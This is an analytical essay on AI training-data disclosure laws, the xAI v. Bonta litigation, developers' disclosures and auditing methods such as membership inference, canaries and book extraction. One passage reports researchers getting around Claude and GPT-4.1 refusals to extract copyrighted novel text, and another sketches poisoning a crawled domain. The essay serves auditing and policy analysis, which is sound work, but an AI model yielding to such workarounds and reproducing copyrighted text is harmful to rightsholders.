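Researchers and policymakers have often described data disclosures as nutrition labels for AI. Shen and colleagues find that US nutrition labels are a poor model because the authorities largely left it to food companies to make sure the labels were accurate.

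They report that 48% of products the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) randomly sampled in 1994 misstated their vitamin A and C content, and that the agency secured only two court injunctions for misleading labels from 1998 to 2008. The underlying data, from *Food Labeling* (2008), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), are somewhat less damning.

The FDA tested 300 food products in 1994. Vitamin A and vitamin C were each outside the allowable range in 48% of the samples, though 87% of all the nutrient values were within range. When the FDA repeated the test in 1996, the failure rate had dropped to 12% for vitamin C but was still 47% for vitamin A. The vitamin A failures may be partly due to the difficulty of measuring it consistently. The FDA then stopped random testing, citing limited resources and other priorities. It later tested mainly products that already looked suspicious,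 so the 24% failure rate it found between 2000 and 2006 is a poor estimate of the rate for food labels in general.

The number of injunctions also understates how much enforcement there was. GAO found two in the fiscal years 1998 to 2007, one of which followed a 20-year history of violations, and a third came soon afterwards. But the FDA seized 21 products in those ten years. Between 2002 and 2007 it also sent 463 warning letters that cited labelling violations and refused 15,226 lines of imported food with such violations.

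The types of violation the FDA caught are better evidence for Shen and colleagues' argument than how often it acted. Among the violations behind the import refusals, 25% were missing nutrition information, 18% were missing ingredient names and 12% were labels without English. An inspector can spot all of these by reading the label. False and misleading information made up 2%. GAO notes that inspectors who review imported food, unlike those who visit a factory, cannot see the ingredients on the shelves or the product's formulation. GAO had already warned in *Nutrition Labeling* (1994) that visual reviews would not verify nutrient values. The AI Office is in a similar position to an inspector reading a label when it notices that a summary has no list of domains.

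A label can also follow the rules and still mislead. *Bringing Transparency Back to U.S. Food Law* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) summarises work by the law professor Lisa Heinzerling, on whom Shen and colleagues rely. In one of her examples, the FDA lets a label state zero trans fat if the food contains less than 0.5 grams. The EU template's 3% threshold for naming public datasets is less permissive, because providers cannot report the smaller ones as zero.

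Food labels are easier for outsiders to check than training disclosures. Anyone can buy a carton of juice and have a laboratory measure the vitamin C, without the manufacturer's permission. A food company therefore has to expect tests by rivals and consumer groups even if the FDA does nothing. Rivals can also sue, as the US Supreme Court confirmed in 2014 when it allowed the juice maker POM Wonderful to sue Coca-Cola over a pomegranate drink. Inspecting a finished AI model does not show what went into it, and no test of its outputs could reveal, for example, what the annotators earned. A rival AI company that suspected a false training summary would have much less evidence to bring to court.

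The analogy is too pessimistic in another respect. In 2007 the FDA was responsible for more than 65,000 domestic food firms, and its labelling office had the equivalent of about ten full-time staff working on food labels. The AI Office has far fewer models to supervise, so random checks, which were beyond the FDA's capacity, could cover a good share of them every year. These checks would also count as independent, since the AI Office is independent of the providers. The disagreement with the Commission's position is therefore mainly about whether anyone compares the statements with the data.

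This criticism applies much more strongly to California. AB 2013 names no enforcement agency and has no audit provisions. Shen and colleagues expect enforcement to run through the state's Unfair Competition Law, under which the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties must show that the failure to disclose cost them money and can obtain only an injunction or restitution, so an author would do better to sue for copyright infringement.

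### Whether disclosure changes conduct

Accurate disclosures might still change very little. Shen and colleagues argue that disclosures work through the market only if readers understand them, have better products to switch to, and put enough pressure on developers to make them improve. The recruitment firm might understand a training summary but have no better product to switch to, because every suitable model learned from scraped web pages.

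Developers may also comply in ways that defeat the purpose of disclosure. After US law required food labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient because declaring too much was less risky for companies than declaring too little. A developer can similarly state that its data "may include" every kind of material. Shen and colleagues want journalists, academics and nonprofits to interpret disclosures for the public, which is roughly what the AI Accountability Lab does with its grades.

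Companies' record of voluntary disclosure suggests that market pressure has been weak. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Some of the fall comes from changes in method, because the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, made several stricter and scored a different set of companies. The results on training data are poor whatever the cause of the fall, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that training data was opaque in earlier editions too.

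| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% |

Data acquisition covers how a company obtained its data. Data properties covers the data's size, languages and subject mix, whether a third party has direct access to it, and whether an outsider could replicate it from the description. Eight of the 13 companies scored zero on data properties, and at least 11 earned no point for third-party access, the indicator closest to independent checking. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise the model's abilities.

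IBM's scores suggest that companies could disclose far more if they wanted to. The top three companies overall, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, so business customers may have some influence after all. Or these companies may simply have less to fear from disclosure. Wan and colleagues cite copyright litigation as a reason for secrecy and note that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Penalties under AB 2013 would reach that amount only after 600,000 violations at $2,500 each. It is not clear how a court would count violations, but the penalty probably would not persuade a developer with a serious copyright problem to be candid.

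The index has two limits. It scored models that were current in May 2025, before the EU's duties began. Companies have since had to publish some of the information it covers, such as the names of their crawlers. Like the AI Accountability Lab's grades, its scores also measure openness, not accuracy.

### The choices behind a list of datasets

A complete and accurate list of datasets would still leave out why the developer chose them. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that accountability depends on these reasons because they determine whose data goes in and whose interests the developer protects. Orr's clearest example is web crawling. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own crawlers, but outsiders don't know how the crawlers discover new pages or which pages they collect first. Research that Orr cites suggests that such choices can favour older,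 well-linked, English-language sites of established institutions. A list of domains ranked by size would reveal some of that imbalance, but the owner of a missing site still couldn't tell whether the crawler never found the site or a filter later removed it.

Orr also distrusts the documentation itself. Developers build datasets through trial and error, then write up the process as an orderly series of steps, so readers cannot see that other choices were possible. In an earlier study based on interviews with dataset creators, Orr (2024) concluded that datasets reflect personal judgments and trade-offs made under institutional constraints. Better documentation forms may not solve this. *From Reflection to Repair* (2026), a review of 59 publications on dataset documentation tools, found that their designers often cite accountability as their goal but tend to offer overly general tools based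 on their own needs.

This criticism applies most strongly to public documents, since the EU's confidential technical documentation must explain the main design choices. But the provider writes that explanation, perhaps long after making the choices. Internal messages, earlier versions of a filter and notes on rejected datasets would be better evidence, but reading them would require inside access.

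### What a vague but binding statement can do

Defenders of disclosure could accept most of these criticisms and still think the laws worthwhile. Hugging Face's *Policy Questions Blog 1* argues that minimal information about data sources will not support full accountability, but that other forms of regulation need it to work. If a privacy authority reads that a developer trained on users' chats, it can ask for the legal basis. The FDA was able to find errors in vitamin C figures only because companies had to print them.

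A binding statement also creates its own liability. If a provider's summary is false, the Commission can fine the provider without proving that it infringed anyone's copyright. An employee who knows the truth can report a specific false sentence. Developers evidently think these duties could harm them. xAI challenged AB 2013 in court and, Orr reports, is appealing after a federal court denied its challenge in March 2026.

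This is a good reason to keep the disclosure duties, but it applies only to statements that could turn out to be false. OpenAI's "No" to training on user interactions with GPT-5.5 is such a statement, although its narrow wording limits its value. Google's statement that its datasets may include copyrighted material would be true of almost any dataset.

Honest developers also provide a disproportionate share of the leads. Naming a dubious dataset invites lawsuits, but if a company leaves it out, rightsholders have nothing to pursue unless an employee talks. Without checks, a disclosure law can therefore leave honest companies worse off than dishonest ones.

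Shen and colleagues advise lawmakers not to require disclosures that are impossible to verify unless they also create the means to support them. It would be a mistake to apply this advice so strictly that lawmakers drop the question of whether a developer trained on user data. An outsider cannot confirm a "No", but an employee can contradict it, and an inspector with access to the company's records may be able to test it. It would be better to keep such questions, require answers specific enough to be wrong, and check some of them at random.

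## The case for keeping training records confidential

Developers are most reluctant to publish specific answers about training. They argue that details of their training data are valuable because rivals lack them, and that some of the lists critics ask for are impossible to compile. They also warn that publication would invite lawsuits, help attackers and expose personal data. By signing the EU's Code of Practice, however, several large developers have agreed to give a regulator such details in confidence.

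### Data selection as a trade secret

The leading developers use broadly similar model designs and much of the same hardware, so data is one of the main things that sets their models apart. xAI, which makes the Grok models, argues for secrecy in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), using legal data as an example. Any developer would think of collecting rulings from court websites, but fewer might think of Justia, a free legal site, or take the trouble to assemble briefs on common legal questions. If xAI had to name such a source, its competitors could collect the same material and xAI would lose its advantage. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, the company also told the court that OpenAI would almost certainly acquire any important dataset it learned xAI was using, and that xAI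 would do the same.

xAI says the same about the size of its datasets and its methods for cleaning them. This is plausible for an unusual source, or for a filter that took months to develop. It is much weaker for a rough total. A developer that learns a rival trained on "tens of trillions" of tokens still has no idea what to collect. Nor would anyone gain much from reading that xAI used Common Crawl, which every developer already knows about.

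### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* gives the timeline. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, exempts systems that serve only security purposes or the operation of aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. LawAI, a legal research group, points out that it has no exception for trade secrets.

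xAI's property argument relies on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. A trade secret is worth something only while its owner can keep others from learning it, so xAI argues that forced publication amounts to taking it, and California offers no payment.

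That precedent also gives California an answer, because the court held that Monsanto could not expect secrecy for pesticide data it submitted to the federal government when the law already allowed disclosure. California could make a similar argument about datasets that xAI assembled after September 2024, when the governor signed AB 2013. That argument would be weaker for the data behind older Grok models, which the law also covers.

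The free speech argument depends largely on how strictly the courts review the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California would need a compelling interest and a law closely tailored to it. But LawAI explains that the Supreme Court's *Zauderer* precedent generally lets governments require purely factual, uncontroversial disclosures under a much looser standard. xAI contends that AB 2013 would fail any test, because consumers care about how well a model performs and only competitors have the expertise to use details of its data. This seems too sweeping, since photographers and novelists want to know about the data whether or not the model performs well, and the recruitment firm's clients might too.

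xAI's remaining argument is that the law is too vague, since it does not define "dataset" or say how general a "high-level summary" may be.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. JD Supra's *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI’s Trade Secret Defense* summarises the reasons. Bernal accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had relied on generalisations and hypotheticals and had not shown how its datasets differed from its competitors'. On vagueness, he remarked that xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint. On speech, he treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test than the one xAI wanted, as Popular AI (2026) recounts in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

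According to MLex (2026), Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" but not a likelihood. JD Supra's headline claim that the court upheld the law therefore overstates the ruling.

The ruling shows that defending a trade secret in public is awkward, because the owner has to describe the secret. But courts can receive such evidence under seal, and xAI's own motion cites an order protecting OpenAI's training data during a copyright case. xAI could have asked to describe one or two unusual datasets to the judge in private.

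It is also unclear whether xAI has lost any secrets so far. It posted a short disclosure at the end of December 2025 and told the court that the disclosure revealed no secrets. It fears that California will find it inadequate and demand more. That fear is reasonable, because the law's twelve topics are a minimum and, as Popular AI notes, the state's Justice Department has asked for money to enforce the law.

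xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) covers its opening brief, in which xAI said that California had offered the lower court no justification except "consumer curiosity". Bonta answered that the law gives consumers factual information to help them choose between products, as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief on California's side, which it describes in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

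The court heard the case on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December, and AB 2013 remains in force. The judges are deciding only whether xAI should have temporary relief, but legal experts in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* worry that a ruling could undermine other American laws that require AI companies to publish information.

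### What developers have posted under AB 2013

So far, California's AB 2013 has not made developers disclose much. xAI's disclosure is about a page at the end of its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its systems in under 300 words. Anthropic's disclosure is longer and goes through the statute item by item, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). Tyler Johnston quotes much of it in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*

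| Topic | xAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public internet data, third parties, users, contractors, internally generated data | Public data, partners, users, human trainers, synthetic data | Public web pages, third parties, users, data-labelling services, internally generated data |
| Size | Trillions to tens of trillions of tokens | Trillions of tokens | Billions of tokens |
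| Copyright | Public-domain data, and data xAI "has the necessary rights to use" | "May" include copyrighted data | "May" include material under others' rights |
| Personal information | "May incidentally" include it | "May" include it | Present "incidentally" in internet data |
| Collection period | Since March 2023 | Since about 2018 | Varies; refers readers to model documents |
| First use | Start of training for each of eight models | 2021 | No dates |

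None of these three companies names a dataset it trained on, and Google's statement is no more specific. xAI does not answer the copyright question, because a developer can have the right to use a work that is still under copyright. Johnston thinks Anthropic's "billions of tokens" is far too low, and he is probably right. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on 15 trillion tokens. "Billions" would mislead most readers, though it is not strictly false, since a trillion is a thousand billion.

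Johnston also objects that Anthropic mentions neither its programme of buying and scanning printed books nor the pirated book collections revealed in litigation. The scanned books might fit under data from third parties. The pirated collections belong in the disclosure only if Anthropic trained a covered model on them, rather than just downloading and storing them. Readers cannot tell from the disclosure whether Anthropic trained on them.

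xAI has been more forthcoming in Europe, where it has to fill in a template. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) states that it trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. It also says that xAI holds commercial licences for text and images, that its crawler collected data from January 2024 to June 2026, and that Grok models generated some of the training data. xAI can hardly claim any of this as a secret in California now. But the summary names no public datasets, and where the template asks for domain names xAI lists kinds of site, as OpenAI did. The European summary therefore does little to test xAI's claim that naming its sources would help competitors.

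Small open developers have published much fuller summaries, some of which earned top marks from outside graders. This is good evidence that such a summary is affordable, but weaker evidence that publishing one is harmless. According to the developers' reports compared in Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, the Swiss model Apertus used only public datasets, and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 used public and synthetic data. Neither developer had an unusual private source to protect.

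Bria, which trained its image model entirely on licensed pictures, is a somewhat better test. It reported 479 million images when the template asked only for a range. However, a rival that wanted the same pictures would still have to negotiate licences, so Bria risked less than a company whose best source is a website anyone could crawl.

### Listing every copyrighted work

Another California bill, *Assembly Bill No. 412* (California Legislature, 2025), would have gone further by requiring developers to tell copyright owners about the use of their works. As Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it, the bill would have let owners who received no list or notice sue for the greater of $1,000 per violation or actual damages, plus legal costs. If a court counted each owner as one violation, a developer that failed to answer 100,000 owners would owe at least $100 million.

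The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that developers could not comply because there is no complete register of copyrighted works to check their data against. Copyright does not depend on registration, so a developer with a few billion web pages would have to work out who owns every photograph, blog post and product review on them, and many pages do not list an owner. The foundation also argued that the burden would fall hardest on small developers, who cannot afford large legal teams.

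This objection to a complete list of works and owners is convincing, but it is much weaker when an owner asks about one work. A novelist can supply the text of her book, and the developer can search its data for matching passages without consulting any register. Building a searchable index of trillions of tokens costs money, and the search may miss translations or altered copies, but the developer could still report what it searched for and what it found.

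OpenAI opposes requiring developers even to tell copyright owners whether their works are in the training data. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reports that OpenAI's copyright counsel, Mark Gray, told legislators in December 2025 not to impose this requirement. Gray pointed to the company's growing cooperation with copyright holders, including its contract with the Associated Press. Such contracts do little for photographers whose archives are too small to be worth negotiating over.

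The lists that developers do produce can also be unreliable. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a hearing in a copyright case where Meta had identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training material. The judge thought it "rather fanciful" that there were no others. Meta may have found the search difficult, or it may not have searched thoroughly.

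AB 412 stalled in the state Senate in July 2025, and legislators held it over to 2026. It had to pass before the two-year session closed at the end of August 2026, and there is no clear sign that it did.

### Lawsuits, attackers and personal data

Developers have reason to fear that if they disclose their training sources, the owners of those works could use the list to sue them. American courts are still deciding when training on copyrighted works is lawful, and even a developer that wins must pay to defend itself.

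This explains why developers stay quiet, but it is a poor reason for the law to help them do so. Keeping owners uninformed blocks weak claims, but it also blocks claims with merit, which owners should be able to bring. If too many claims lack merit, legislators can clarify the law on training or make weak cases cheaper to dismiss.

The security argument is that attackers could use details of the data to tamper with a model. Someone who knows that a developer regularly crawls a neglected website could buy its domain when the registration lapses and plant text there, hoping to influence the next model. Someone who knows exactly how a filter works could write material that gets past it. These are good reasons to withhold filtering code and a crawler's future schedule, but weaker reasons to withhold a list of large sites the developer has already crawled, since an attacker could guess most of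 them.

Developers have not relied much on this argument in the fight over AB 2013. xAI's motion is based on property, speech and vagueness claims. xAI does reserve the right to redact its safety publications to protect public safety and national security, but it does not explain in that clause how a summary of training data would endanger either.

Privacy is a stronger objection, at least to opening up the datasets themselves. Anthropic's *Model training notice* acknowledges that some of the material the company gathers will incidentally contain names, contact information, and details of people's work and lives. If a developer published its dataset, a CV that someone had taken down years ago might become public again. Even a search tool could cause harm, because a stalker could enter a phone number and see what appears alongside it. A developer could reduce that risk by requiring users to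 enter a long passage and telling them only whether the dataset contains it.

A list of domains is much less of a privacy problem because it need not reproduce anything from the pages, although a few domain names identify individuals. The privacy argument therefore supports limiting who can read or search the data, but not refusing to say where the data came from.

### What confidential disclosure would solve

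Most of these objections are much weaker if the developer shows its records only to a regulator that must keep them confidential. xAI's rivals would not learn which legal sources it uses, attackers would not see its filters, and a few officials could inspect personal data on secure premises without republishing it. Some risk would remain, because officials may later work for a competitor and a store of several developers' records would attract hackers. The regulator could limit both risks by inspecting records at the developer's offices and taking away only what it needs.

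Confidential disclosure alone would not help the recruitment firm, which would still have the same few ticked boxes. The firm could test its own software for discrimination, but its clients could not learn from those tests whether the provider had trained on scraped CVs.

The regulator could publish the result of its check without the records behind it. It might say that it had compared a summary with the provider's inventories and crawl logs and found no material omissions. This would give the firm more reason to believe the summary without exposing the provider's secrets. Developers who object only to publishing their records should be able to accept this.

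Those who trust a regulator to enforce disclosure, those who want independent checks and those who want confidentiality disagree mainly over four questions. How much can people learn about a model's training data from its outputs? If they can learn a lot, customers can do some of the checking themselves. What can an inspector with inside access establish, and what could a developer still hide? Can a developer prove a claim about its data without publishing the data? If so, much of the case for secrecy disappears. And when nobody can show whether a statement is true, should the loss fall on the developer, the customer or the person whose work or data the developer may have used?

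## What a customer can learn about training data through an API

The recruitment firm can send text to its supplier's model and read the replies. Researchers have devised several tests that use this access to judge whether a model was trained on a particular text. Some need only the replies. Others also need the probabilities the model calculated while writing them, and some work only if somebody planted marked text before training. All of them depend on the API serving the model that the provider's documents describe.

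### How membership inference works

A membership inference test estimates whether a given text was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) defined the basic version in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They showed that it could work on classifiers trained through commercial services from Google and Amazon, including one that used hospital discharge records.

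A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The simplest test looks up the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next in the text and averages their negative logarithms. The result is the loss:

loss(x) = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

Training lowers a model's loss on the training texts, so a low loss on a text suggests that the model trained on it. But a cliché has a low loss whether or not the model trained on that copy of it. Most tests therefore correct for how predictable the text is. One subtracts a second, reference model's loss on the same text. Another compares the loss with that of slightly altered versions of the text, and a third uses only the least likely tokens.

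The likelihood-ratio attack is one of the strongest tests, and it corrects for predictability more directly:

1. The tester trains many reference models, each on a random half of a large pool of texts, so that about half of them train on the text in question.
2. The tester measures each reference model's loss on that text. This gives one range of losses for models that trained on it and another for models that did not.
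3. The tester measures the target model's loss on the text and calculates how likely that loss would be in each range.
4. If it is much more likely in the first range, the tester concludes that the target model trained on the text.

Few customers could do this, since it means training dozens of models on data similar to the provider's. Even the simple loss test is hard to run when an API returns text without probabilities. The customer then has to estimate them by asking for a continuation of the same text many times and counting how often each token appears. For a token with a probability of one in 1,000, the customer would need several thousand replies to estimate that probability with any accuracy.

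### From near-chance results to somewhat better ones

Early tests of whether a text was in a large language model's training data performed poorly. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five such tests on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers trained it on the Pile, a public dataset with separate training and test sets, so the researchers knew which texts the models had trained on. They scored each test by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training text above a random unused one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

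The best test against the largest model scored 0.558 on the whole Pile. No test scored above 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code.

Duan and colleagues give two main reasons for the poor results. Developers usually train on a huge dataset only about once, so a single text has little effect on the model. Unused texts also overlap heavily with training texts. In the average unused Wikipedia passage, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences also appeared somewhere in the training data, and for code the figure was 76.9%. Some earlier studies reported much better results, but they compared older training texts with newer unused ones, so their tests probably picked up differences between the two periods. Changing a few tokens in a training text was also enough to make the tests confidently classify it as unused.

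These tests were fairly weak, so a stronger one might still succeed. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, checked this by training more than 4,000 reference models and running the likelihood-ratio attack. When they trained models with a single pass through a normal amount of data, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 depending on model size. It reached 0.797 when they trained one model on the same data ten times.

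The attack clearly beat guessing, and 713 of the 1,000 texts it ranked as most likely to be training data were. But for many individual texts, its result was close to chance and could change with the order in which the model had processed the data. The largest model had only about a billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, so the figures may not apply to them. For a given amount of data, larger models were easier to test.

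More recent work tries to do without the probabilities. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) estimates how likely a text is from the model's written continuations alone. Across several commercial models, its test flagged on average 42% of the training texts at a false-positive rate of 5%. This is much better than chance, but it is hard to confirm because researchers have to infer which texts the provider of a closed model used, and wrong inferences would distort both percentages. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks for these tests, avoids this problem by using OLMo 2, whose developers published the data from every stage of training.

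### What a positive result is worth

Suppose a test flags 5% of the texts that a provider used and 1% of those it did not. A flag is then five times as likely for a used text as for an unused one, so it multiplies the odds of use by five:

odds after a flag = odds before × (5% / 1%)

If the customer initially thought there was a 50% chance that the provider had used the text, a flag raises the odds from 1:1 to 5:1, which is a probability of 83%. The absence of a flag multiplies the odds by 95/99, which lowers the probability only from 50% to 49%.

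The chance that a flag is correct depends heavily on the starting probability. A famous novel that circulates in pirated book collections might well start at 50% or higher, but one person's CV could start at 1%. If the recruitment firm tested 10,000 CVs of which the provider had used 100, it would get about 5 correct flags and 99 false ones, so a flagged CV would have only about a 5% chance of having been in the training data.

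The same calculation for a test as good as the one in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* gives:

| Used texts flagged | Unused texts flagged | Probability before | After a flag | After no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 50% | 83% | 49% |
| 5% | 1% | 1% | 4.8% | 0.96% |
| 42% | 5% | 50% | 89% | 38% |
| 42% | 5% | 1% | 7.8% | 0.6% |

A negative result from the stronger test is more informative, but it still leaves a 38% chance that the provider trained on the text, which is far too high to conclude that the provider left it out.

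### The unknown false-positive rate

These calculations assume that the customer knows how often the test flags texts that were not used in training. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that nobody outside the company can know this for a commercial model. A novelist who wanted to convince a judge that a provider used her novel would have to show that the model would probably behave differently if the novel had not been in its training data. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without the novel, perhaps many times. She has neither the data nor the money to do this, and the training method is usually secret.

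Researchers have tried three ways around this, and Zhang and colleagues reject all of them as proof.

- Some measure how often the test flags texts written after the model's training ended. Those texts mention newer people and events, so the model may find them less predictable for reasons unrelated to training.
- Others try to remove such differences from the comparison texts. This helps, but leaves a test that detects little and applies to few texts.
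- Others use versions that the author never published, such as earlier drafts. But publishing a text causes other people to quote it. A model that trained on the quotations could favour the published version without having trained on the article itself.

In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) imagined an auditor presenting a membership inference test in court. They found that these tests often flagged samples that were not in the training data but closely resembled samples that were, and pointed out that the accused company could use this to discredit the auditor.

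The objection is a convincing argument against treating a flag as proof, but a weaker one for ignoring flags altogether. A regulator choosing which of 80 summaries to check could reasonably start with a model that several tests had flagged, and then ask for the records.

### Testing a whole dataset

Weak evidence about single texts can add up. The test from the worked example, run on 1,000 texts from one archive, should flag about 50 if the provider used the archive and about 10 if it did not. If the results are independent, chance would rarely move either number by more than about 15, so the two cases are easy to tell apart. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on large language models only when the tester pools many documents.

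This method, called dataset inference, suits a newspaper or a picture agency better than a person with one CV. It usually relies on token probabilities, but two papers describe versions that don't need them. The version in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) uses only the model's replies, and works if the provider trained on at least half of the dataset. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) splits the dataset in two, trains the model further on one part, and measures how the model's replies to the other part change. The change tends to be larger if the model had already trained on the data and partly forgotten it. This works on some commercial models, if the provider sells further training as a service.

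Dataset inference can support a provider's claim that it trained a model on a named dataset. It could also detect a dataset missing from the provider's list, which would contradict a claim that the list is complete, but overlap between datasets makes this difficult. Many public text datasets are filtered copies of Common Crawl, so a model trained only on Common Crawl might test positive for several of them.

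A customer cannot reliably use the same arithmetic to show that a provider excluded the archive. Inferring exclusion because only 10 of the 1,000 texts raise a flag assumes that the test would have flagged 5% of used texts, and a customer does not know that rate for a closed model either. Hayes and colleagues found that texts from early in training are harder to detect, and Duan and colleagues found the same of data from which the developer had removed duplicates. A provider could have used the whole archive once, early in training, and left almost no trace. The objection about comparison texts also applies to datasets, since pooling 1,000 texts that share a small bias makes that bias look like overwhelming evidence.

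### Texts planted before training

A rightsholder who acts before training starts can avoid the problem of the unknown false-positive rate. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number, called a canary, to each article before posting it. After the model comes out, the publisher compares the model's loss on the real number with its loss on other numbers the publisher could have drawn.

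If the model never trained on the article, it has no reason to favour the real number over the alternatives. With 999 random alternatives, the real number has a one in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss. More generally, if the publisher chose its canary at random from a set *X*, and counts a result as positive when the canary ranks among the top *k*, then:

false-positive rate ≤ *k* / |*X*|

The publisher doesn't need to know anything about the provider's data or training method, because the randomness comes from its own draw.

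A simpler version could work without token probabilities. The publisher could prompt the model with the words before the number and see whether it supplies all nine digits. A model that had not trained on the number would guess it correctly about once in a billion attempts. The publisher would have to switch off web search first, or the model might look up the page.

Canaries cannot help an author whose book came out ten years ago. A provider's filters might remove strange numbers, and the model may not memorise a number it trained on only once. A positive result shows only that the canary got into the training data, possibly through another site that had copied the article.

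Some researchers have therefore tried marks that are harder to remove. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes five kinds of canary, including ones that steer the topic of a document. It gives an AUC above 0.86 even if someone paraphrases the whole text. However, it takes the expected strength of its canaries from earlier research on membership inference, so the result needs confirmation on large commercial models.

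*Leave No TRACE* (2025) marks a whole dataset by rewriting it so that a secret key slightly influences the choice of words. The owner later checks whether the model's replies show the same pattern, counting only the places where several words would have fitted. The test detected the mark with four datasets and three families of models, and marking about half of the training data was enough. But these experiments used fine-tuning, which trains an existing model on a small dataset. One publisher's archive would be a tiny fraction of the data in pre-training, so the signal would probably be much weaker.

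Canaries are also a customer's best test of a common exclusion claim, that the provider does not train on customers' data. In *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), an auditor opens ordinary accounts with a provider, uploads realistic documents that contain a hidden marker, and asks the model questions that make it use the documents. A provider that keeps its word may train on the question, the answer and the user's feedback, but not on the documents. If the marker later affects how the model behaves, the provider has probably trained on the documents.

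The recruitment firm could try something similar by sending the model invented CVs with random reference numbers, then testing whether the next version could complete those numbers. If it could, the empty box for user data on the new model's form would be hard to explain. The firm would learn very little if the new model could not complete them.

### Extracting memorised text

A model sometimes reproduces its training data. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, where the model's weights encode a text in some form, from extraction, where someone gets the model to write it out. A model can memorise a text that nobody manages to extract, and it may never memorise most of its training data.

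Extraction needs no token probabilities, so it is well suited to an API. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried it on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more. They then counted how much of the book the model had reproduced nearly word for word, ignoring any passage shorter than 100 words. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, their best runs gave these results:

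| Model | Share of the book reproduced | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The figures are not comparable across models because the researchers used different settings for each. Gemini and Grok complied with the request, but the researchers had to get around refusals from Claude and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 then stopped at the end of the first chapter, so its 4% may reflect its safeguards more than what it had memorised.

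The control was a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had finished training. None of the models could continue it.

This is very strong evidence that the training data contained the text, but weaker evidence about where the text came from. A provider could have taken the novel from a pirated collection or scanned a printed copy, and a first chapter could have come from a bookseller's free sample. The evidence also does not necessarily contradict what the providers have disclosed. xAI must have trained Grok 3 on most of a novel that is still under copyright, but the company says only that it has the rights it needs, and it could argue that American law allows such training without a licence.

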